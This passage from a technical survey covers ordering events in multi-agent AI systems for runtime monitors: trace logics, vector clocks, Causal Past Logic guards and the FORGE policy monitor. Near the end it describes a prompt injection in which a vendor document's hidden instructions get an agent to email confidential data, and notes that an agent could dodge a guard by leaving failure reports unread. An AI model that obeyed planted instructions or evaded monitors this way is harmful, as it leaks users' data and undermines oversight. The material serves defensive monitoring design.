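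Events that don't belong to a failing pair can still run in parallel. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (Yuan, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to language models that control robots. In its system, calls that need exclusive use of the same resource run in the order the agent submitted them, and other calls run outside that queue. A second arm movement waits for the first to finish, but the agent can examine an image it already has while the arm moves.

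Sometimes a tool can prepare its work before making the result visible. Khan describes a sequencer for this case, which lets calls run in parallel but holds back each effect until all earlier calls have finished. If the calls finish after *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, … seconds, the effect of call *k* becomes visible after

max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₖ) seconds.

This number never decreases as *k* grows, so no effect can become visible before an earlier one. If three calls take 5, 1 and 3 seconds, their effects all become visible after 5 seconds, in the order the agent issued the calls. Running the calls one at a time would take 9 seconds. The method doesn't work for a tool that sends an email or a payment as soon as it runs.

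A sequencer doesn't order events that bypass it, such as when the administrator revokes the credential through a separate web page. It also can't place an action in the order if the reply never arrives, because the action may or may not have taken effect. In this situation, Yuan and colleagues' system blocks further actions while it tries to recover the record, and marks the request as uncertain if it can't. A monitor should treat the order of such an action and any later one as unknown.

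### Numbers issued by the shared resource

If both events involve the same resource, the resource can number them as it carries them out. For example, the server that holds the list of valid credentials could assign the next number to each revocation and each use of a credential, and return that number with its reply. The monitor then sorts the entries by number, so it doesn't matter if they reach the log late or out of order. Numbering adds no waiting beyond what the resource already requires. However, it requires changes to the resource and the log format, and the operator may not control the resource.

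Many data stores already keep a version number for each item and can refuse a write based on an old version. Khan ran an experiment without this check, in which four agents shared a block of memory in Letta, a platform for agents with long-term memory. In each of six rounds, all four read a plan and tried to add a step. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared because another agent's write replaced them. With a version check, the store would have refused the outdated writes and the agents would have had to redo them.

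Numbers from different resources can't be compared. If the file store gives A's read the number 57 and the mail server gives B's email the number 12, the order of the read and the email remains unknown.

A less obvious problem arises when a service uses an outdated copy of a resource. A service that checks credentials against version 7 of a list will accept one that the administrator revoked in version 8, even if the revocation happened minutes earlier. The version number shows that the service used the old list, but not whether it accepted the credential before or after the revocation in real time. The rule's author has to decide whether the rule should depend on the version used or on the real-time order.

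### Synchronised clocks

Clocks can order events that share no resource. Khan mentions that globally distributed databases use synchronised clocks for consistency. Suppose every timestamp is within ε of the true time, and events A and B have timestamps *s* and *t*. A happened no later than *s* + ε and B no earlier than *t* − ε, so A came first if *t* − *s* is greater than 2ε. If the gap is smaller, either could have come first. With an error bound of 10 milliseconds, the timestamps must be more than 20 milliseconds apart to establish the order.

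The operator has to keep every machine's clock synchronised and have good reason to trust the bound on clock error. If even one clock's error exceeds that bound, two events can be recorded in the wrong order without anyone noticing.

For agents, the length of a call may matter more than clock error. If the log has only start and finish times, the call's effect could have happened at any moment between them. If one call runs from second 10 to second 13 and another from second 12 to second 12.5, the log doesn't show which took effect first, even with perfect clocks. To avoid this, the tool has to record when its action takes effect.

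Clocks can also enforce an order that the operator plans in advance. Suppose the administrator announces that a credential will expire at time *T*, and every service receives the notice beforehand. If each service refuses the credential once its own clock reaches *T* − ε, none will accept it after *T*. But a service whose clock runs fast may refuse it up to 2ε too early.

Timestamps may show the order of one revocation and use, but not of another pair that are too close together in time. A fixed independence relation can't express this difference. When the timestamps don't settle the order, the monitor needs a verdict that covers both orders.

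### What locks and version checks cost in practice

Khan measured the overhead of preventing stale reads, in which one agent acts on a value that another has since changed. In the locking strategy, an agent locks the data before reading it, and the system drops any conflicting operation. In the snapshot strategy, an agent works from the values it read at the start. When the agent tries to save its result, the store checks whether those values have changed and rejects the result if they have.

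Khan ran 100 sessions of each of three workloads under each strategy. In the first, an editor and a reviewer worked on one document. In the second, one agent planned and another carried out the plan. In the third, three agents handled a support ticket in turn. The stale-read rates below are for GPT-4o.

| Strategy | Stale reads: editing | Stale reads: planning | Stale reads: tickets | Extra cost on tickets, GPT-4o | Extra cost on tickets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
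|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 0% | 33% | – | – |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 62% | 124% |
| Snapshots | 0% | 0% | 3% | none detected | none detected |

Locking added little or no overhead on the other two workloads. With Claude, locking roughly doubled the median time for a ticket session, from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. The snapshot strategy missed three stale reads because it didn't check agents that read but didn't write. In a later comparison of matched sessions, snapshots used about 8 per cent more tokens on the planning workload.

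Snapshots use more tokens when there are more conflicts. In 155 matched sessions with GPT-4o mini, the percentage increase in token use was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts that the store rejected, so rejecting half of all attempts would raise token use by about 54 per cent. Conflicts may be much rarer in existing systems. Khan found no stale reads in 600 recorded runs from a public collection, although the software could parse only about half of it.

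These overheads exclude lost work, though both strategies discarded the reviewer's update in every session of the editing workload. That workload guaranteed a conflict because both agents had to read the document before either changed it. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and Khan says the stale-read rates don't show how common the problem is in production. The results are most useful as evidence that the overhead of ordering events depends heavily on how often they conflict.

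### Parallel calls in LangGraph's ToolNode

Khan also tested ToolNode, a component of the widely used agent framework LangGraph. When a model issues several tool calls in one turn, ToolNode starts them all at once. Each call takes effect when it finishes, so a fast call can take effect before a slow one that the model listed first.

The test used LangGraph 1.2.5 and the five set-up calls, from creating a database to switching on live traffic. The prompt described the task and the tools but included no instruction to make parallel calls.

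| Model | Turns with several calls | Turns whose effects came in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30 of 30 | 22 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 of 30 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 60 | 0 |

In total, the effects came out of order in 24 of 33 batches of calls. With GPT-4o mini, this happened in 4 of 12 batches of two calls and in all 18 batches of five. In some runs, live traffic went to a database that didn't exist yet. Claude avoided the problem because it made one call at a time, so an operator could introduce it just by changing models.

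The model's calls and ToolNode were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and the time they took. No reordering occurred when all the tools took equally long, but when their times differed, the effects always followed the order in which the calls finished. The experiment therefore identifies the cause convincingly, but 24 of 33 is not an estimate of how often deployed agents have this problem.

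In all 33 batches, the transcript listed the results in the order in which the model issued the calls. A monitor reading the transcript would have seen the database created before traffic went live, even when traffic went live first. It would have accepted those runs even though it correctly declared the two calls dependent. To catch the violation, the log has to record when each call takes effect.

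A transcript may not preserve the order of the calls either. In the forum post *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a LangGraph user reports that tool responses sometimes entered the message history in the wrong order, which led OpenAI's interface to reject the conversation. This is only one report, but it is another reason not to infer the order of effects from positions in a transcript.

Khan then replaced the standard executor with one that ran each call only after the previous one had finished. None of the 33 batches came out of order. By the usual 3/*n* approximation, the 95 per cent upper bound on the reordering rate is 9.1 per cent. The design is stronger evidence than the count, since a call can't overtake one that finished before it started. Khan describes the replacement as an application of the sequencer that holds back effects, but running one call at a time is a simpler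 method. Khan doesn't report how much time this added.

Running calls in order doesn't help if the model chose the second call's arguments before seeing the first call's result. In another forum post, *How can I stop a particular tool from being called in parallel*, a developer describes a chatbot that answers questions from a database. One tool fetches the database's schema, which describes its tables, and another checks and runs a query. The model sometimes calls both at once. A sequencer would run the schema call first, but the model would already have written the query.

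The remedy here is to make the model issue the calls in separate turns. According to Strands Agents, some models have settings that affect this, and Anthropic has an explicit one for parallel tool use. If the log records each model turn as an event, readers can also check whether the model had received the schema before it wrote the query.

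## Temporal logics that cannot tell reorderings apart

A closure test needs a rule that has already been written. The alternative is to write the rule in a logic whose formulas describe the partial order of events, so that every formula is trace-closed. *Distributed Versions of Linear Time Temporal Logic* (Thiagarajan and Henriksen, 1998) surveys the early logics of this kind, and Leucker builds monitors from a later one.

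### Configurations

Ordinary LTL evaluates a formula at a position in a log, and that position determines which events have happened so far. In a partial order, the events so far depend on how far each agent has got. Trace logics therefore replace the position with a configuration, a finite set of events that contains every predecessor of each of its members.

The trace of hrreh has five events, h₁, r₁, r₂, e and h₂. After h₁, agent A may have made zero, one or two reads, and agent B may or may not have sent its email. That gives six configurations, and the empty set and the full set bring the total to eight. The set {h₁, r₂} is not a configuration because r₁ comes before r₂. Each ordering of the trace passes through six of the eight configurations. For example, hrreh never passes through {h₁, e}.

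### Evaluating a formula

Leucker uses a version of LTL over traces that Volker Diekert and Paul Gastin simplified from an earlier logic. Besides "true", "not" and "or", it has two operators. At a configuration *c*:

- ⟨a⟩φ is true if adding one event of kind a to *c* gives a configuration where φ is true.
- φ U ψ is true if ψ is true at some configuration *d* that contains *c* (possibly *c* itself), and φ is true at every configuration that contains *c* and is strictly contained in *d*.

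Over traces, F φ is true at a configuration *c* if φ is true at *c* or at some configuration that contains it. Written alone, ⟨a⟩ means that an *a* can come next. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the empty configuration. Equivalent logs have the same trace, so they get the same verdict.

In this logic the hand-over rule is ¬F⟨r⟩F⟨h⟩F⟨e⟩. To evaluate it on the trace of hrreh, start from the empty configuration and look for the forbidden pattern:

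1. At {h₁} a read can come next, and adding it gives {h₁, r₁}.
2. From there, a hand-over can come next only at {h₁, r₁, r₂, e}, because h₂ depends on everything before it.
3. Adding h₂ gives the full set, after which there is no email.

Choosing the other read or letting the email happen earlier also fails to produce a match. The pattern does not occur, so the rule accepts the trace.

Translated the same way, the log-order rule becomes ¬F⟨r⟩F⟨e⟩. At {h₁} a read can come next, and at {h₁, r₁} the email can, so the formula rejects the trace and every ordering of it, including herrh, which the original log-order rule accepts. The translated rule is closed because it is stricter. It forbids any email that could have come after a read, even if the log shows the email first. Someone using the logic gets no warning that this includes emails unrelated to the read.

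### How "until" covers every configuration in between

The formula ⟨h⟩(F⟨e⟩ U ⟨h⟩) requires the first event to be a hand-over. After that, an email must still be to come at every point until another hand-over can come next. Under the ordinary reading, hrreh satisfies the formula because the email comes just before the last hand-over. The orderings hrerh and herrh do not, because a read comes between the email and that hand-over.

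In the trace, the first step leads to the configuration {h₁}. Another hand-over can be the next event only at the configuration {h₁, r₁, r₂, e}. The table shows whether F⟨e⟩ is true at the configurations from {h₁} to {h₁, r₁, r₂, e}.

| Reads so far | Email not yet sent | Email sent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false |
| 1 | true | false |
| 2 | true | end point, where h₂ can come next |

The log hrreh goes down the middle column and reaches the end point in its last step, so it never passes through the two configurations marked "false". But "until" requires its first condition to hold at all five configurations before the end point, including those two, so the formula is false for the trace and for all three of its orderings.

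### From ISTL to local logics

In Shmuel Katz and Doron Peled's logic ISTL, a formula can require something of one ordering of a trace or of all of them. Its basic statements describe the state of the whole system. Thiagarajan and Henriksen warn that such statements easily make a logic undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a formula is satisfiable. A fragment of ISTL that uses only "at some future configuration" is decidable with exponential memory.

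Thiagarajan's TrPTL, the first trace logic modelled on LTL, gives each agent its own operators. It evaluates them at the agent's view, which consists of the events the agent took part in and everything that precedes them. For example, once h₁, both reads and the email have occurred, B's view is {h₁, e}. TrPTL can express the requirement that at most one agent is in a critical section at any reachable configuration, but Thiagarajan and Henriksen found nested statements about the whole system hard to express. Their decision procedure also has to track which agent has the latest information about each of the others, and the number of states needed for this grows faster than exponentially with the number of agents. A fragment of TrPTL avoids this tracking by letting a formula switch from one agent to another only at an event they share.

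Formulas in TLC, by Rajeev Alur, Peled and Wojciech Penczek, describe causal paths, in which each event is an immediate predecessor of the next. LTrL formulas are again evaluated at configurations. In *An Expressively Complete Linear Time Temporal Logic for Mazurkiewicz Traces*, Thiagarajan and Walukiewicz (1996) proved that LTrL can express every property of traces that first-order logic can. LTrL also had formulas for "the latest event could have been an a", but Diekert and Gastin showed that these were unnecessary.

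Gastin, Mukund and Kumar (2003) argue in *Local LTL with past constants is expressively complete for Mazurkiewicz traces* that a logic with this expressive power is tractable only if it evaluates formulas at single events. Logics that do this are called local, and those that evaluate formulas at configurations are called global. The complexities below are for deciding whether some trace satisfies a formula.

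| Logic | Where it evaluates formulas | What it can express | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTL | configurations along orderings | properties of some or all orderings | exponential memory for one fragment; some related logics are undecidable |
| TrPTL | each agent's view | no more than first-order logic; whether it matches it was open in 1998 | polynomial memory |
| TLC | events along causal paths | less than monadic second-order logic | polynomial memory |
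| LTrL, with or without the past formulas | configurations | exactly first-order logic | non-elementary |
| Local LTL with past constants | single events | exactly first-order logic | polynomial memory |

Monadic second-order logic extends first-order logic with variables for sets of events. "Non-elementary" means that no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the cost.

A local logic can express the hand-over rule simply, as the requirement that no event satisfies r ∧ F e. Here F e is true at an event if an email follows it in the partial order. The formula doesn't need to mention h, because a read can precede an email in the partial order only through a hand-over. If the agents later share a folder and the declaration includes the resulting dependencies, the same formula covers that route too. Some local logics also have a concurrency operator, Eco, and r ∧ Eco e is true at a read if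 some email is unordered with that read.

### What expressive completeness guarantees

In first-order logic over traces, variables stand for events. A formula can require an event to be of a certain kind, or one event to precede another, and can use "for every event" and "for some event". The hand-over rule, for example, is

¬∃x ∃y (r(x) ∧ e(y) ∧ x ≤ y),

which forbids a read x that precedes an email y.

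Thiagarajan and Henriksen cite a theorem that LTL can express a trace-closed rule exactly when first-order logic over traces can. Every trace-closed LTL formula therefore has an equivalent in an expressively complete trace logic, and every formula of that logic has an equivalent in LTL. Someone with a library of trace-closed LTL rules can move all of them to the trace logic, or stay with LTL and still express any rule the trace logic could.

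But the theorem does not guarantee that the formula stays the same. In ordinary LTL, F(⟨r⟩ ∧ ⟨e⟩) is false for every log because only one event can come next, so it is closed. Over traces, the same formula is true whenever a read and an email are concurrent, so it expresses a different property.

A correct translation may also need extra conditions. The trace formula ¬F⟨r⟩F⟨e⟩ is equivalent to this LTL formula:

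G(r → G ¬e) ∧ G(e → ¬(¬h U r)).

The first half is the log-order rule. The second half forbids a read after an email unless a hand-over comes between them, because without a hand-over the read could have happened first. With many kinds of event, the LTL version has to cover every chain of dependent events that could determine the order, while the trace formula stays the same.

Some closed finite-state rules cannot be expressed in LTL or any of the first-order trace logics. One is "the number of emails is even", which a two-state automaton can check. Thiagarajan and Henriksen describe a logic by Peter Niebert, νTrPTL, that is as expressive as monadic second-order logic and has an essentially exponential decision procedure, but they consider its syntactic restrictions awkward and found it unclear how to express global properties in it.

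### Why global logics cost so much

Walukiewicz (2005) proves in *Difficult configurations* that deciding satisfiability for LTrL is non-elementary, even without the past formulas. The proof uses two mutually independent sequences of events. A configuration is then a pair of positions, one in each sequence, and "until" can impose a condition on all such pairs at once.

This lets a short formula describe very long binary counters. Suppose a formula can compare two counters of *n* bits, one in each sequence. A longer counter consists of 2ⁿ bits, each preceded by an *n*-bit index. The new formula requires that whenever a configuration is just before two equal indices, the bits after them are equal. "Until" applies this condition to every pair of positions, so it compares the two longer counters bit by bit.

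The longer counters can index still longer ones. If the first counter has three bits, the next three have 8, 256 and 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) bits. Each level adds another exponential, while the formula for level *k* has length only 2^O(*k*). With counters this long, a formula can number the memory cells of a Turing machine and express that each step of its computation follows from the previous one. Deciding whether the formula is satisfiable then also decides whether the machine accepts its input, so the computation required grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

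Two kinds of event in each sequence are enough for the worst case. The declaration for the Coder and the Tester meets this condition, because the Coder's c1 and c3 are both independent of the Tester's t1 and t2. A realistic declaration therefore doesn't rule out the worst case.

Nested "until" operators cause this growth, and typical agent rules contain few of them. The trace versions of the hand-over and budget rules use only "eventually" and ⟨a⟩. But Walukiewicz proves that the problem is EXPSPACE-hard even for formulas restricted to these operators, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with exponential memory.

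Local logics avoid this because they evaluate each formula at a single event. *Uniform satisfiability problem for local temporal logics over Mazurkiewicz traces* (Gastin and Kuske, 2010) assigns an automaton to each operator. The automaton reads a log whose events are marked to show where the operator's arguments and the combined formula hold, and it checks that the marks for the combined formula are correct. For a fixed declaration, these automata can be built in advance. Running them together takes memory polynomial in the length of the formula, so satisfiability is in PSPACE, as it is for ordinary LTL.

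This result covers any local logic whose operators can be defined in monadic second-order logic. If the declaration is part of the input, the problem stays in PSPACE for the usual operators. For less common operators, each extra alternation between "there is a set of events" and "for all sets of events" in the definition can add an exponential to the complexity.

Walukiewicz still sees a case for global logics, because people can state requirements about configurations directly in them. LTL's low complexity is useful only because many properties people care about have short formulas. The lower bound implies that some short global formulas have no short equivalents in the local logics with low complexity, so using a local logic can require long formulas.

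### Leucker's monitor

Leucker's construction turns a formula φ of the global logic into a three-valued monitor for ordinary logs.

1. Build one automaton that accepts every ordering of every trace satisfying φ, and another that does the same for ¬φ.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some endless log.
3. Make these the accepting states for finite logs. The first automaton then accepts a log if some continuation satisfies φ, and the second accepts it if some continuation violates φ.
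4. Make both automata deterministic and run them together. The verdict is "violated" if the first rejects, "satisfied" if the second rejects, and "inconclusive" if both accept.
5. Merge states that no continuation can distinguish.

Equivalent beginnings of a log form the same configuration, so the monitor gives them the same verdict.

For the formula ¬F⟨r⟩F⟨e⟩, the result is a machine with four states, starting in N.

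| State | What has happened | On r | On h | On e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | no read, and no email since the last hand-over | R | N | E |
| E | no read, but an email since the last hand-over | V | N | E |
| R | a read | R | R | V |
| V | violation | V | V | V |

The verdict is "violated" in V and "inconclusive" in the other states. State E, which the log-order automaton lacks, records that a read arriving now could also have come before the email. Both re and er now end in V. After e and then h, the machine returns to N, because the hand-over fixes the email's place before any later read.

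Leucker's Lemma 1 mistakenly states that the three-valued trace logic coincides with three-valued LTL when all actions are independent. The two logics coincide when no two actions are independent, as the surrounding text requires, because each trace then has only one ordering. If r and e are independent, the trace logic must give the orderings re and er the same verdict, while LTL can give them different verdicts.

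Leucker describes the final monitors as optimal in size, since the last step minimises them. However, the size of the automaton built in the first step can be non-elementary in the size of the formula, so a tool could run out of memory before it reaches a small final monitor. There is no implementation or evaluation yet, and Leucker names both as the next step.

### Choosing between a trace logic and a closure test

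Leucker also discusses writing rules in ordinary LTL and testing them for closure. Both approaches produce the same monitor for the same rule, because the minimal machine for a given set of verdicts is unique. The choice therefore affects how people write rules and how much work it takes to build the monitor, but not how the monitor behaves.

In the worst case, ordinary LTL needs far fewer computing resources. Its closure test is in PSPACE, and its monitor is at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This comparison assumes formulas of similar length, but Leucker notes that the LTL formula for a rule may be non-elementarily longer than the shortest trace formula, which would eliminate the advantage.

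Peled and colleagues developed their test because no trace logic available in 1997 satisfied them. They objected that each one lacked simplicity, could not express some relevant properties, or had no known elementary decision procedure. Walukiewicz later showed that LTrL has no elementary decision procedure. Work on local logics has since answered the objections about expressiveness and complexity. Gastin and colleagues proved one such logic expressively complete, and Gastin and Kuske's complexity bound applies to it. Simplicity is harder to judge, and Leucker considers it unclear whether compact trace formulas are easier to understand than longer LTL ones. The formula r ∧ F e is short, but its reader has to remember that F follows the partial order determined by the declaration.

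This dependence on the declaration is a practical weakness. If someone changes which events are declared independent, a trace formula remains closed but its meaning may change without anyone noticing, whereas an LTL formula keeps its meaning and rerunning the closure test shows whether it is still closed. For example, the trace formula ¬F⟨r⟩F⟨e⟩ is the ordinary log-order rule if r and e are dependent, but a much stricter rule if they are independent.

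The witness from a failed closure test can also show an operator that the log-order rule should have been about hand-overs. Someone who writes that rule in a trace logic gets no such witness, but could get some of the benefit by checking the formula against a few example traces before using it, including one with a concurrent read and email.

For most agent rules today, ordinary LTL with a closure test is the better choice, because most of the rules are short and existing software can translate the formulas and run the search. A trace logic is worth considering when a rule is about causality or concurrency itself and the LTL version would have to list every way one event can affect another. A local logic would suit such rules best. The later steps of Leucker's method need only automata that accept exactly the orderings of the satisfying and violating traces, and Gastin and Kuske's method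 can build these automata for local formulas. Combining the two methods should therefore give monitors without the non-elementary first step, but someone would still have to build and test such a tool.

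## Rules about what an agent could have known when it acted

Many rules that mention order, such as the log-order rule, are meant to be about influence. A monitor can check for influence by working out, for each action, which earlier events could have affected it, much as local trace logics evaluate formulas at single events. Two systems from 2026 implement this check in monitors for AI agents.

### Happens-before and the causal past

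Lamport introduced the relation "happens before" in *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, which appeared in 1978. He took the idea from special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, adapt the relation to AI agents. One event happens before another if one of these rules, or a chain of them, leads from the first to the second:

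- **Local order:** an agent's earlier events happen before its later ones.
- **Message order:** a message happens before anything its receiver does after receiving it.
- **Tool order:** a call happens before its result, and the result happens before any later event that uses it.

Two events are concurrent if neither happens before the other. The causal past of an event consists of everything that happens before it.

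If a rule's verdict on each action depends only on that action's causal past, the rule is closed by construction. All orderings of a trace share the same partial order, so each action has the same causal past in all of them and gets the same verdict. In all three orderings of hrreh, for example, the email's causal past contains only the first hand-over. The rule "no external email with a confidential read in its causal past", which is the hand-over rule in another form, therefore accepts all three. To reconstruct the partial order, the monitor needs a log that shows which receipt belongs to which message.

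When a monitor blocks actions under a closed rule such as "not both a read and an email", the order of the two still determines which one goes ahead. Causal rules avoid this because their verdicts don't depend on what unrelated agents have already done. If the agents attempt the same actions, the same ones go ahead in every ordering.

However, such rules can't enforce a limit shared by agents that don't communicate. Suppose two agents each send two external emails without hearing from each other. Each email has at most one other email in its causal past, so a causal version of the budget rule allows all four.

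### Vector clocks

Agents can track happens-before while they run by using vector clocks, which Fidge and Mattern invented independently in 1988–89, according to *Lamport's Arrow of Time* (2026). Each agent keeps one counter for every agent and adds 1 to its own counter at each event. Every message carries a copy of the sender's counters. For each agent, the receiver keeps the larger of its own value and the one in the message, then adds 1 to its own counter.

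Suppose A reads a file and sends B a message, while B sends one email before receiving the message and another afterwards. With A's counter first, the clocks are:

| Event | Clock |
|---|---|
| A reads the file | (1, 0) |
| A sends the message | (2, 0) |
| B sends the first email | (0, 1) |
| B receives the message | (2, 2) |
| B sends the second email | (2, 3) |

One event happens before another exactly when none of its counters is larger and at least one is smaller. So the read happens before the second email. It is concurrent with the first email because (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have one larger counter.

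The counters grow as long as the run continues. For agents that synchronise directly, as in Mazurkiewicz traces, a finite-state device called a gossip automaton can track whose information is more recent. *An expressively complete local past propositional dynamic logic over Mazurkiewicz traces* (2024) calls this tracking problem fundamental and very difficult. No deterministic finite-state method can solve it when any number of messages may be in transit.

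### Causal Past Logic

Benedikt Bollig presents Causal Past Logic (CPL) in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*. The paper describes runs as message sequence charts, in which each agent's line of events is called a lifeline. A send with no arrow to a receipt represents a message still in transit. Each event also records the values of its agent's variables at that moment.

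In a chart, influence runs only from sender to receiver. Suppose B sends an email before A hands over to it, and A makes a read after the hand-over. If the hand-over is a single event h shared by A and B, the email precedes the read. If it is a message in a chart, A can send it without waiting for B, so the email and the read are concurrent.

A CPL formula is true or false at an event. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has these operators:

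- Y φ ("previous"): the agent has a previous event, and φ was true there.
- φ S ψ ("since"): ψ was true at this event or an earlier one of the same agent, and φ has been true at every event of that agent since then.
- @A(φ): φ is true at the latest event of agent A visible from here, meaning the latest one in the causal past or the present event if it belongs to A.
- @A.x: the value of variable x at that latest visible event.

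If each agent records its current action in a variable, B can use the formula ¬@A(true S action = read) to check the hand-over rule before sending an email. The formula is true when A had made no read by its latest event visible to B.

CPL adapts PT-DTL, an older logic for distributed programs from *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004). A PT-DTL formula belongs to one process and can refer to the latest state that this process knows of another. PT-DTL assumes that every process knows the others' initial values. In CPL, another agent's value is undefined until one of that agent's events becomes visible, and any comparison that uses an undefined value is false.

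Two conditions that look equivalent can therefore give different results. Suppose a merge requires that a security agent has reported no critical problem, and the agent has not reported anything yet. If "≠" is a separate comparison rather than the negation of "=", then @Security.status ≠ critical is false and blocks the merge, but ¬(@Security.status = critical) is true and allows it.

### A merge while a failure report is in transit

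Bollig uses CPL for guards, conditions that an agent evaluates to choose its next step in a workflow. In the main example, a TestRunner and a Security agent check a patch, an Orchestrator proposes merging it, and a Committer decides. The TestRunner may keep testing after the required tests have passed, so it can find a failure later. The part of the guard about tests is

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = passed) ∧ @TestRunner.candidate = candidate.

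The first half requires that the tests have passed and that no failure or new round of testing has since become visible. The second half requires that the result is for the version now proposed, since otherwise the Committer could merge a changed patch based on tests of the old one. The guard has matching conditions for the Security agent.

The following log leaves out the Security agent and the initial assignment of the patch. The clocks list the TestRunner, the Orchestrator and the Committer in that order.

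| Log entry | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TestRunner records "passed" | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | TestRunner sends this result to the Committer | (2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | Committer receives the result | (2, 0, 1) |
| 4 | TestRunner records "failed" | (3, 0, 0) |
| 5 | TestRunner sends the failure report | (4, 0, 0) |
| 6 | Orchestrator proposes the merge | (0, 1, 0) |
| 7 | Committer receives the proposal | (2, 1, 2) |
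| 8 | Committer decides | (2, 1, 3) |

The failure report is still in transit at entry 8. According to its clock, the Committer knows of two TestRunner events, and the second has the status "passed". The guard is therefore true, and the Committer merges the patch. A monitor that reads the whole log finds the failure at entry 4 and blocks the merge.

Entries 4 and 5 are concurrent with everything the Orchestrator and Committer do here. Moving these two entries to the end of the log therefore gives another ordering of the same chart, which the log-reading monitor would accept. The causal guard gives the same answer for both logs.

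### How the monitor works and what it costs

Each agent can evaluate a guard without the whole chart. It keeps a vector clock and a row for every other agent. The row records the truth value of each part of the guards at the other agent's latest visible event, along with the values of any variables the guards refer to. Messages carry copies of the clock and the rows. When a message arrives, the receiver copies a row only if the message's counter for that row's agent is higher than the receiver's, so a delayed message can't replace newer information with older.

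After each event, the agent re-evaluates the formulas from their smallest parts upwards. For "since", it uses the equation

φ S ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ)),

so it has to remember only the value at its previous event, not its whole history.

Bollig proves that, for any chart and any ordering of its events, the value an agent computes at an event equals the formula's truth value at that event in the chart. The proof assistant Lean has checked this theorem and the definitions of charts, formulas and monitor updates. The Lean proof represents the monitor's tables as mathematical functions and leaves out the finite tables, the executable evaluation of formulas and the bounds on size. It therefore verifies the method but not the Python program that implements it.

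The measurements below give the monitor's median time to process a received message and the extra data that each message carries.

| Test | Agents | Atomic conditions | Variables tracked | Time | Data per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | – | 1 | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| Few agents | 2 | 16 | 4 | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| Many agents | 32 | 16 | 4 | 0.56 ms | 17.0 KB |
| Long formula | 8 | 64 | 4 | 0.76 ms | 14.1 KB |
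| Long formula, many variables | 8 | 128 | 128 | 2.90 ms | 58.0 KB |

These times are negligible compared with a language-model call, which usually takes seconds, but they exclude encoding and sending the messages. The extra data could matter more when many agents exchange short messages.

Bollig also had OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, write workflows with guards from short descriptions. All six runs eventually produced correct workflows. In one, Codex first wrote "since" outside the @ operator, which applied the condition to the wrong agent's history. It found the mistake through its own tests. People could easily make the same mistake, because both versions look reasonable.

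### Which question each verdict answers

The causal guard determines whether the information the Committer had received justified the merge, which matters for judging the Committer's conduct. The global log is evidence about whether anyone had found a failure by the time of the merge. That matters for preventing damage, so it is reasonable to object that the Committer merged a patch another agent already knew to be broken. An observer who had seen the failure could have stopped the merge.

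A causal rule can also be stricter than a rule about log positions. Suppose a payment requires prior approval, and the log shows an approval just before the payment, but the paying agent had not received it. A rule about log positions accepts this payment, while a causal rule rejects it. Under a causal rule, missing information makes prohibitions more lenient and requirements stricter. The merge guard contains both, since it requires a visible pass and forbids merging when a later failure is visible.

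Even a monitor with a "global view" has only the information that has reached it. In practice it is one more participant with its own causal past, though usually a larger one than any single agent's. The monitor can prevent harm only if the merge waits for its permission, which puts all the information the monitor had when it gave permission into the merge's causal past. A report of a failure found just after that can still arrive too late.

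The Committer may have seen no failure without knowing that there is none. Nemati (2025), in *Compositional Verification of Concurrency Using Past-Time Temporal Epistemic Logic*, applies the stronger condition, knowledge, to Peterson's algorithm, which stops two program threads from entering a critical section at the same time. Nemati proves that the two threads are never inside together if each enters only when its own observations rule out a conflict.

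The Committer could meet a similar standard if the TestRunner could mark a version "final pass" and never changed that status. Once the Committer had seen this status, no contrary report could be in transit. The merge would have to wait until testing finished, and a problem found later would require a new version and a new decision. The guarantee would cover only what the TestRunner found, since its tests could still miss a bug.

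A workflow can also build the required order into its messages. The language in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* lets a workflow's author place an action causally after a human approval, and the programs it generates for the individual agents preserve that order. Including a review step doesn't by itself guarantee that order. In one of the paper's examples, a human reviews a plan while another agent carries it out. The review reaches the agent that writes the final summary, but it doesn't delay execution.

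Waiting for messages helps only if agents read them. An agent that can choose when to open its inbox could keep a failure report out of its causal past by leaving it unread. If this is a concern, the system should deliver any unread reports before the agent reaches a guarded decision.

### FORGE and rules about dependence

CPL distributes the monitoring among the agents. Palumbo and colleagues instead describe FORGE, a central monitor that records events and checks each sensitive action before it runs. FORGE stores the events in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later one that may depend on it. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language for deriving facts from other facts.

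One rule stops an agent from sending secrets under the influence of untrusted text. An event counts as tainted if it is an untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. An event counts as carrying a secret if it is a sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one. FORGE blocks an external send that is both tainted and carries a secret. The definitions are recursive, so they cover dependency chains of any length, including chains that pass through several agents.

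Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains hidden instructions to email internal data to an outsider. The agent reads the document, then a confidential file, and tries to send the email. Both the document and the file are in the email's causal past, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE would allow an email that depended only on the vendor's document, because no secret would be involved.

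In a similar attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the agent leaked top-secret plans in all five trials when its only protection was an instruction not to leak them. With FORGE and the rule about tainted secrets, it never leaked them and still completed the harmless task in all five trials.

FORGE's rules are closed by construction only if they refer solely to events the action depends on. The policy engine keeps a copy of the session's graph and waits until that copy includes the action's whole causal past. The copy may also contain concurrent events, so a rule such as "block if any agent has read a secret" could give different verdicts depending on which of them had already arrived.

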